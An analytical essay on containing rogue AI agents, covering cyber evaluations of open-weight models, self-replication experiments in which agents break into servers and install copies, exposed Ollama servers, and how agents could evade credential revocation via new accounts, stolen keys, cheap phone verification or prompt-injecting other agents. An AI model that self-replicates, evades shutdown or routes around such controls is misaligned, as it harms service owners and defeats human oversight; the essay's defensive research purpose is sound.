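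Open-weight models that lag closed models by a few months can still be much less capable if the closed models have just improved sharply, as they did in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which the agencies estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the strongest American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the strongest models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

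The agencies conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access. Their simulated network had a deliberate path to the goal, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real networks would probably be harder to attack. After the Hugging Face break-in, Epoch AI wrote that open-weight models did not yet have the cyber capability involved, but AISI says it can't predict from its figures whether open-weight models will make the same jump.

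Governments could also limit the release of dangerous open-weight models, and Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to doing so. Models that can run only on specified hardware would be useless to a thief, but they don't yet exist even as working prototypes. Limiting future releases also wouldn't affect the copies people already have. Barnett and colleagues hope that governments could leave personal computers unmonitored, except in a world where sufficiently advanced models have already spread.

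### Model servers open to the internet

*Silent Brothers*, a study by the security company SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning service Censys, gives a sense of how many people run their own models. Over 293 days, the study found 175,000 publicly reachable computers in 130 countries running Ollama, a free program for using language models on one's own machine. About 23,000 of these computers produced most of the activity.

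Some of the computers were in the cloud and others in homes, according to The Hacker News (2026), so cloud providers could switch off some of them. The rest would be difficult to reach through the network. SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse* reports that the computers were spread across 4,032 separately run networks, so disconnecting them all could involve thousands of organisations.

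This is a poor estimate of the number of self-hosted agents. It leaves out computers that a home router or company firewall hides from scans, and it includes many that people may use only for chatting. Nearly half could handle tool calls, but those may not all have had a harness attached.

The open servers could also help an agent that isn't self-hosted. Ollama doesn't require a password by default, so an agent banned by its inference provider may be able to get output from a stranger's computer instead. Nobody is checking its requests there, and the owner may notice only that the machine is slow. SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* quotes the researchers' warning that a server connected to tools "can execute privileged operations", so a rogue agent might also be able to use the owner's tools.

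### Evidence that agents can copy themselves

In 2024 METR described a threat it called *rogue replication*, in which AI agents acquire money and computing power, copy themselves and evade shutdown. This was mostly a forecast at the time, but researchers have since tested parts of it.

AISI built a set of tests called RepliBench to cover what an agent would need to do to replicate itself. It would need to obtain its model's weights, install itself on other computers, acquire money or computing power, and keep running without being removed. The first step is easier for an agent built on an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights.

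*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that success on AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. AISI saw no model try to replicate spontaneously, and considered an attempt unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. AISI scored the necessary skills separately, and an agent that can do each step may still fail to do them in sequence.

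Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence in May 2026 by telling an agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model and harness there. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs in which it didn't refuse the task (33 per cent). If the 11 refusals count as failures, the rate falls to 27 per cent. Refusals offer little protection, though, because an operator can reword the task or train the model to stop refusing.

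Qwen3.6-27B ran on a single data-centre chip that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. Air and colleagues think it could also run on a gaming card, although they didn't test this. In one demonstration, it spread without human help from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy attacking the next server.

Claude Opus 4.6 did better, succeeding in 29 of the 36 runs it didn't refuse. Because it had no access to its own weights, it installed an open-weight Qwen model instead. A hosted-model agent could therefore leave behind a self-hosted one, which would be unaffected if Anthropic closed the hosted agent's account.

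The servers in these tests were much easier targets than most real ones. Each had one simple flaw, no defences and login details stored where the agent could find them. The researchers also told the agent which server to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle for a real agent would probably be finding a vulnerable server with enough chip memory to run its model. The results are good evidence that an open-weight agent can complete the sequence under favourable conditions, but they don't show how far one would get on the open internet.

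Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, so an agent could make several in a night, and responders who find one have reason to look for others immediately. Changing the stolen password would keep the agent from logging in to that server again, but a copy already running there no longer needs the password, so the server's owner would have to stop it.

AI companies have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic once listed it among the capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, but removed it from those thresholds in its 2026 policy. OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't delay a model's release. These policies cover only the companies' own models, so they would not have restrained Qwen even before these changes.

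Outside experts were more worried about criminals using agents to automate familiar hacking techniques than about AI getting out of control on its own, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. If they are right, the typical self-hosted agent that spreads will have an operator who wants it to spread. It won't strictly be rogue, because its operator authorised what it does. Defenders will have the same few layers available to contain it, but the operator won't be willing to shut it down.

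### Where revoking credentials works

Supporters of revocation can argue that it closes the gap left by the inference and cloud layers, because a self-hosted agent still has to use other people's services. Revocation does largely close the gap for services that require a credential and check whether it is still valid.

The argument is strongest when the agent needs money or computing power. Renting a machine usually requires an account with a cloud provider and a means of payment, and either the cloud provider or the payment company can refuse. Revocation can therefore make it hard for an agent to rent more machines, unless it can open new accounts.

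But the agent can do many other things without presenting a credential of its own.

| What the self-hosted agent does | Effect of revoking its credentials | Who else could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Pays through its payment service | The service refuses the payment | Its internet provider |
| Sends email from its own mail server | None | The recipients' spam filters or its internet provider |
| Gets model output from an open Ollama server | None | The server's owner, by requiring a password |
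| Breaks in through an unpatched flaw | None | The target's owner, by fixing the flaw |
| Gets another agent to act for it | None | The other agent's operator, or the services that agent uses |

Some services have to remain open to strangers. Mail servers, for example, accept messages from unknown senders because otherwise nobody could write to a new contact. If the agent's email service closes its account, the agent can set up a mail server on its own machine and send messages without anyone's permission. Many servers would treat a message from an unknown home internet address as spam, so the agent would reach fewer people.

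If an agent breaks in through an unpatched flaw, fixing the flaw works better than revoking credentials, and it also stops other attackers from using that flaw. But the owner has to know about the flaw, and small businesses can leave old software running for years.

The hardest of these gaps to close may be the self-hosted agent's ability to act through other agents. For example, it could email the manufacturer's purchasing agent with hidden instructions to order 50 pumps for delivery to a new address. If the purchasing agent obeys, the supplier receives an order with a regular customer's valid key. The supplier can revoke that key to stop the orders, but this cuts off the manufacturer and leaves the self-hosted agent free to email somebody else. Requiring agents to identify themselves to one another would help only if the purchasing agent then ignored instructions from strangers, which depends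 largely on how well it resists prompt injection.

### An illustrative case with 1,000 agents

To illustrate how much the layers might achieve together, suppose there are 1,000 rogue agents, each taking 100 actions a day. Suppose 600 use hosted models, 250 run open-weight models on rented machines, and 150 are self-hosted. These figures are invented because there seems to be no reliable count of agents by where they run.

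1. Inference providers close the accounts of the 600 hosted-model agents. The other 400 continue.
2. Cloud providers stop the 250 agents on rented machines. The 150 self-hosted agents continue, taking 15,000 actions a day.
3. Services revoke the credentials of those 150 agents. If services that check for revocation receive 80 per cent of the agents' actions, 12,000 actions a day fail and 3,000 continue.

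The general formula is

*share of all actions that continue = s × (1 − c)*,

where *s* is the self-hosted agents' share of all actions and *c* is the share of their actions that goes to services that check for revocation. Here it gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, or 3 per cent.

If services revoked every agent's credentials but nobody closed accounts or stopped machines, 20 per cent of all actions would continue, assuming the 80 per cent figure held for every kind of agent. Stopping inference and rented machines without revoking anything would leave 15 per cent. Doing both would leave only 3 per cent, but all 150 self-hosted agents would still be running and able to do harm, so none of them would be contained.

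The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The next table changes one at a time.

| Changed assumption | Actions that continue each day | Share of all actions before the stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 3% |
| Services that check for revocation receive 50% of the self-hosted agents' actions | 7,500 | 7.5% |
| The agents redirect half of their refused actions to places that don't check | 9,000 | 9% |
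| Self-hosted agents act five times as often as the others | 15,000 | 9.4% |
| A tenth of the other 850 agents move to privately owned machines | 4,700 | 4.7% |

How many actions the agents redirect probably depends on why they went rogue. If most are stuck in loops, revocation may work about as well as in the first calculation, but attackers would almost certainly look for services that don't check.

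The calculation also assumes that services know which credentials belong to the 150 agents. If they can identify only half, 9,000 actions a day continue. And the calculation treats all actions as equally harmful, but the ones that continue may be the worst, so cutting actions by 97 per cent could reduce harm by much less.

Better data could replace most of these guesses. Inference and cloud providers could estimate how many of their customers run agents. Self-hosted agents are harder to count. Researchers could set up decoy servers with known flaws and record how many visitors behave like agents, though this would miss agents that never attack anything.

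Researchers could measure the share of actions that revocation reaches by running self-hosted test agents on ordinary tasks for a month and logging every outgoing request. They would sort the destinations by whether they require a credential and how soon they stop accepting it after it is revoked. They would then revoke the agents' credentials and keep logging for another month, inside a network that prevented real harm. Comparing the two months would show how many refused actions the agents gave up on and how many they redirected. The researchers would need to include agents instructed to keep going at all costs, since results from well-behaved agents alone would make revocation look more effective than it is.

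Revocation can also help other organisations find the agents it doesn't stop. An agent that tries a revoked key reveals the address it is calling from, and the service can report that address to the agent's internet provider. If providers used these reports to disconnect 100 of the 150 self-hosted agents, the other 50 would take 1,000 actions a day that no credential check could stop. Those 50 would probably include many that hide their addresses behind relays.

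## Whether agents can return under fresh credentials

Revoking a credential doesn't stop the agent that was using it, and how long the revocation keeps the agent out depends on how hard it is to get another credential. If the payment service revokes the self-hosted agent's key on Monday morning and the agent has a new account by lunchtime, the revocation has kept it out for only a few hours.

The agent, or somebody helping it, may open a new account. It may use someone else's key, either stolen or left exposed by mistake. Or another agent that still has access may delegate some of its authority to the first.

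Most agents that go wrong by accident probably won't try to get new credentials. A manufacturer's purchasing agent stuck in a loop will keep sending a supplier the same order with a revoked key. The manufacturer is more likely to bring the agent back, for example when an employee notices that it has stopped working, gets a new key and restarts it without fixing the bug. Stricter registration wouldn't prevent this, because the manufacturer is a genuine customer. The supplier would have to ask what had changed before issuing the key.

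### A simple model of return

Let *L* be the time a credential works before the service revokes it, and *R* the time the agent needs to obtain a replacement. The agent is then active for this share of the time:

*L ÷ (L + R)*

*L* is the whole delay before a stop, including the time somebody takes to notice the problem. If *L* is one hour and *R* is ten minutes, the agent is active for 60 of every 70 minutes, or 86 per cent of the time. If *R* rises to 24 hours, the agent is active for one hour in every 25, or 4 per cent.

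| Credential lasts | Replacement takes 10 minutes | Replacement takes 1 hour | Replacement takes 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| 1 hour | 86% | 50% | 4% |
| 5 minutes | 33% | 8% | 0.3% |

Only the ratio of registration time (*R*) to the time before revocation (*L*) matters, so revoking credentials twice as fast has the same effect as making registration take twice as long. If agents can replace a credential in ten minutes, a service has to revoke each one within 25 seconds to limit them to holding a valid credential 4 per cent of the time. Few services could detect misuse that quickly, but many could make registration slower.

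Faster revocation and harder registration can only partly substitute for each other. An agent that gets 25 seconds of access and then waits ten minutes returns about 138 times a day, while one that gets an hour and then waits 24 hours returns about once. Both have just under an hour of access a day. If the agent needs five uninterrupted minutes to copy a database, the 25-second limit protects the service much better. If a single request is enough to make a fraudulent payment, the 24-hour wait is better because it gives the agent far fewer chances.

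*L* may also change with each return. If it starts at one hour and halves each time as the service learns to recognise the agent, the agent gets less than two hours in total. But the agent may also learn to avoid being recognised.

### When the agent prepares in advance

The formula assumes that the agent starts looking for a new credential only after losing the old one. A more capable agent could apply for several accounts while its current one still works. If it always has *k* applications in progress, the share of time it is active becomes

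*k × L ÷ R*, up to a maximum of 100 per cent.

If *L* is one hour and each account requires a 24-hour wait, an agent can stay active all the time by keeping 24 applications open at once. A waiting period is therefore weak by itself. The service also has to limit how many accounts one applicant can open, which requires a way to tell applicants apart.

Making registration harder also leaves other routes open. If a new account takes 24 hours but the agent can find an exposed key in ten minutes, *R* is still ten minutes. After OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials, they regained internet access on 8 July 2026 without going through registration.

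The Model Context Protocol allows software to register automatically with a server and receive an identifier that isn't linked to any person or company. If the server revokes that identifier, the same agent may return under a new one within seconds.

### What it costs to pass a phone check

Many online services text a code to confirm that a new account has a working phone number. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks what vendors charge to get fake accounts past this check on more than 500 platforms. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average price in the year to July 2025 was $0.10 for a British number, $0.26 for an American one, $3.24 for an Australian one and $4.93 for a Japanese one. Jon Roozenbeek, who helped lead the research, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier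 to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

At those prices, $100 buys 1,000 verifications with British numbers or 20 with Japanese ones. If each account lasts an hour, the agent gets about six weeks of access with the British numbers and less than a day with the Japanese ones.

When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 per cent of the time with one large vendor and more than 90 per cent with another. If vendors charge for failures, a 21 per cent success rate means each verified account costs nearly five times the price of one attempt, which would still be cheap.

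The Cambridge team attributes the high Japanese and Australian prices to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. Regulation can evidently make fake accounts more expensive, but an agent can often use a number from a cheaper country, because platforms such as Facebook let an account registered in one country work in another. When Russia banned registration on behalf of third parties, vendors stopped offering Russian numbers but kept selling numbers from other countries. A service could counter this by accepting only local numbers, but it would turn away some foreign customers.

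These prices are a poor guide to services that ask for more than a phone number, as many payment services do. An agent facing a stricter check might pay a person to pass it. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 job offers on a marketplace that lets AI agents hire people. The eight offers that involved account or credential fraud paid a median of $13 per worker, and the four that asked someone to lend their identity paid a median of $60 an hour. These figures are rough, because there were so few offers and there is no evidence that anyone completed most of them. But they suggest that involving a person raises the cost of an account from cents to tens of dollars. The marketplace could raise it further by screening offers, since seven simple rules flagged 52 of them with only one false alarm.

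### Payments, deposits and devices

Requiring a payment card makes it somewhat harder for an agent to return under fresh credentials, but Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personhood credentials* that virtual cards have weakened this check. The requirement also excludes people who have no card.

A deposit that the service keeps after misuse has a more predictable effect. If each account required a $10 deposit, the $100 that bought 1,000 British verifications would pay for only nine accounts. This works well against an agent with little money but badly against one that can spend its operator's money. The service would also need a fair appeals process, because it profits whenever it decides that a customer has misbehaved.

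A service can also tie a credential to a device by having a chip in the device hold the secret key and never release it. A thief who copies the agent's files then can't use the key from another machine, which prevents much of the trade in stolen keys. An agent still running on the original device can register again unless the service blocks the device itself, in which case *R* becomes the time needed to get another device.

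### Credentials tied to a verified operator

Chan and colleagues propose linking agents to a legal identity, such as a person or a company, partly because anonymity makes it easy for one person to pose as many people. A trusted intermediary could hold the operator's name and release it only when necessary, for example for legal action.

If the pump supplier required such a link, it could refuse every new key for the manufacturer's agents until a named manager confirmed that the fault was gone. *R* would then depend on how long the manufacturer took to fix its agent, which is what the supplier wants. Refusing new keys would also stop an employee from carelessly restarting the agent.

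The drawback is that an operator could lose access for all its agents because of a single faulty one. A supplier might accept that for a day, but a hospital that lost all its agents would be in serious trouble. Services could reduce the harm by blocking only the agents that do the same job as the faulty one.

Operator checks also depend on how well the operator is vetted. A criminal can set up a new company, and an agent that steals another firm's credential will appear to belong to that firm.

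### Personhood credentials

Services open to the general public can't always ask for a legal name, and many users have good reasons not to give one. Adler and colleagues propose a *personhood credential*, which proves that its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. It would work like this:

1. An issuer, such as a tax authority, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already hold one of its credentials. The check relies on something that happened offline, such as a visit to a passport office.
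2. The person stores the credential on a phone.
3. To open an email account, the phone proves to the email service that it holds a valid credential not yet used there. The service receives a pseudonym that works only with that service, so neither the issuer nor other services can follow the person around.
4. The person lets an agent use the account.
5. If the agent goes rogue, the service bans the pseudonym. The same credential can't produce a second one, so the agent can't come back through that person.

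Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that nobody depends on a single authority. If a service accepts three issuers, a person can open three accounts, and if each lasts an hour, the agent gets three hours in total. Applying early or in parallel doesn't help it. This is much better than a phone check, where money is the only limit.

People could sell their credentials, rent them out or have them stolen. Members of Idena, an earlier system that tested whether its users were human, rented their keys to others. Adler and colleagues reply that limiting the number of accounts per person still makes large-scale abuse much harder. They would also let people cancel and replace stolen credentials, but if replacement is too easy, agents could use it to return.

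Credentials could also exclude people. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and a hostile government might deny credentials to dissidents. Adler and colleagues suggest offering several kinds of issuer and keeping basic services open to people without a credential. These measures are fair to users, but they also leave agents a way to get in, as optional agent IDs do.

Services would gain power too, because a ban would be much harder to escape. Someone whose agent made an honest mistake could permanently lose access to an email service. Adler and colleagues describe a milder penalty for agents, where a person who fails to deal with the harm temporarily loses the ability to vouch for agents. This seems right for accidents, and it gives the operator a reason to fix the agent.

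Personhood credentials work poorly for businesses. The purchasing agent acts for a manufacturer, so a ban would apply to the employee who vouched for it, and a colleague could then vouch for the agent. Business agents need credentials tied to the company.

### A European design and its limits

The European Union's digital identity wallets, which member states must provide by December 2026, could be the basis for such credentials. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) describes a scheme in which a person's wallet proves to an issuer that it holds a state identity document. The issuer then signs a fixed number of anonymous tokens without seeing them, and the person's browser uses up one to start a session at a website. The tokens expire after a set period.

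The number of sessions that one person can start on a site during that period is at most

*k*₁ + *k*₂ + … ,

where each *k* is the number of tokens that one of the site's accepted issuers gives out. Suppose there is one issuer, it gives ten tokens a week, and the site ends each of a rogue agent's sessions after an hour. The agent then gets at most ten of the week's 168 hours, or 6 per cent. Seventeen people renting out their tokens would be enough to restore continuous access.

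The limit doesn't hold yet, because today's wallets let a user delete the pseudonym that the issuer uses to count tokens and create another, which comes with a fresh set. Porcelli expects this to change only when wallets limit each person to one pseudonym per issuer. He also expects issuers to set the number of tokens well above what ordinary reading requires, so ten a week is probably too low.

This design would slow a rogue agent without banning it. Because the tokens are anonymous, a site can't tell that a new session belongs to an agent it has just removed. In Porcelli's ideal version, each person has one pseudonym per site, which changes every period, so a ban lasts only until the next period.

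The design also deliberately lets programs use a person's tokens, and a site can't tell whether the person agreed. An agent that has gone rogue on an employee's computer could use that employee's tokens. Like Adler and colleagues' proposal, the design limits how many identities an agent can use but doesn't check how it behaves.

### Return at the other layers

A ban by an inference provider has the same weakness. Anthropic says that when it bans fraudulent accounts used to resell access to its Claude models, "when one account is banned, a new one takes its place". One network ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once, according to The Hacker News (2026). If Anthropic found those accounts one at a time and each lasted an hour, the network could supply one agent for more than two years. A provider would do much better to identify what the accounts have in common and ban them together.

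An agent wouldn't need to build such a network because others already sell access. Okta found resellers offering 70 to 90 per cent off subscription prices, partly through fraudulent registration.

OpenAI's Control Room is stricter because, according to Raj, a job that runs agents needs an approved safety case as well as an ID. Suspending the safety case when stopping a job would therefore keep an agent out for longer. Otherwise, somebody might be able to restart the same work under a new ID.

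At the host layer, the agent has to find another machine and install itself there. This took 30 to 60 minutes in Palisade Research's tests on weak servers. If a cloud provider waits 24 hours for a customer to answer a complaint and the agent needs an hour to move, the agent is active 96 per cent of the time. Customer identification can raise *R* here, but only for agents that have to open an account in a new name.

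| Layer | What the agent has to replace | What can slow it down |
|---|---|---|
| Service | An account or key | The service's own registration checks |
| Inference provider | An API account, or the whole model | Account checks, and the shortage of equally capable models |
| Host | A machine, with the model and harness installed | Customer identification, and the price of suitable chips |
| Network, near the target | An internet address | Very little |
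| Network, near the agent | An internet connection | The need for a second line or a copy elsewhere |

Agents' return is therefore a problem at every layer. They can return most quickly after an address is blocked and probably most slowly after losing a machine or an internet line, although botnets have recovered within months even from large takedowns.

Revoking credentials has one advantage over halting compute or blocking networks, which is that the service harmed by an agent's return also decides how hard it is to register. A payment service can immediately start requiring a deposit, but it can't make cloud providers check their customers or make relay companies refuse the agent.

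Acting at several layers at once can raise *R* by more than the table suggests, because the agent needs some of these things to replace the others. The purchasing agent might find another supplier key in ten minutes, but if it has also lost its model and has no replacement ready, *R* may have no upper limit. The self-hosted agent keeps its model whatever the services do, so making registration harder matters most for agents of that kind.

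Halting every running copy would keep an agent from returning only if nobody could start another copy. Every plan for a global halt that Barnett and colleagues examined requires substantial control over AI chips, whether by tracking them, monitoring data centres or restricting manufacture. They recommend that countries start tracking chips soon, because tracking will get harder with time.

Dealing with a single self-hosted agent takes less control than that, because *R* only has to be longer than the time it takes to find the server. For example, if an internet provider needs two days to trace and disconnect the agent's line, a registration process that keeps the agent out for three days is long enough.

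### Measuring how soon agents return

Nobody appears to have published how long rogue agents take to return after real revocations, so the values of *L* and *R* used here are illustrative. Services could collect real values by recording, for each revocation, when the agent's credential first worked, when it stopped working, and when the same agent next got in with a different one. They would also record the route it used and whether the cause was an error, an attacker or an agent resisting control.

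Recognising the same agent under a new name is the hard part. Services could compare payment details, delivery addresses and the sequence of requests, but a careful agent would change all of these, so the agents best at returning would look as if they had never come back. To estimate how many returns they miss, services could hire testers to run harmless agents told to get back in after each ban, and count how many of those returns staff recognised.

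A study of how quickly agents return has to include the agents that don't return while it runs. Suppose a service revokes the credentials of 100 agents, 20 return within an hour, and the service doesn't see the other 80 again for three months. If it counts only the 20, the typical return time is under an hour, even though revocation kept most of the agents out.

A service could test its registration checks by assigning them at random. It might require a phone check from half of new applicants and a refundable deposit from the other half, then record how many banned agents came back through each check and how many honest customers gave up. Inference and cloud providers could run the same test on new accounts.

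If agents that went wrong by accident almost never returned, services could rely on ordinary revocation for them and keep stricter checks for applicants who resembled someone already banned. If attackers returned within minutes whichever check they faced, mostly using stolen keys, tying keys to devices would help services more than making registration harder.
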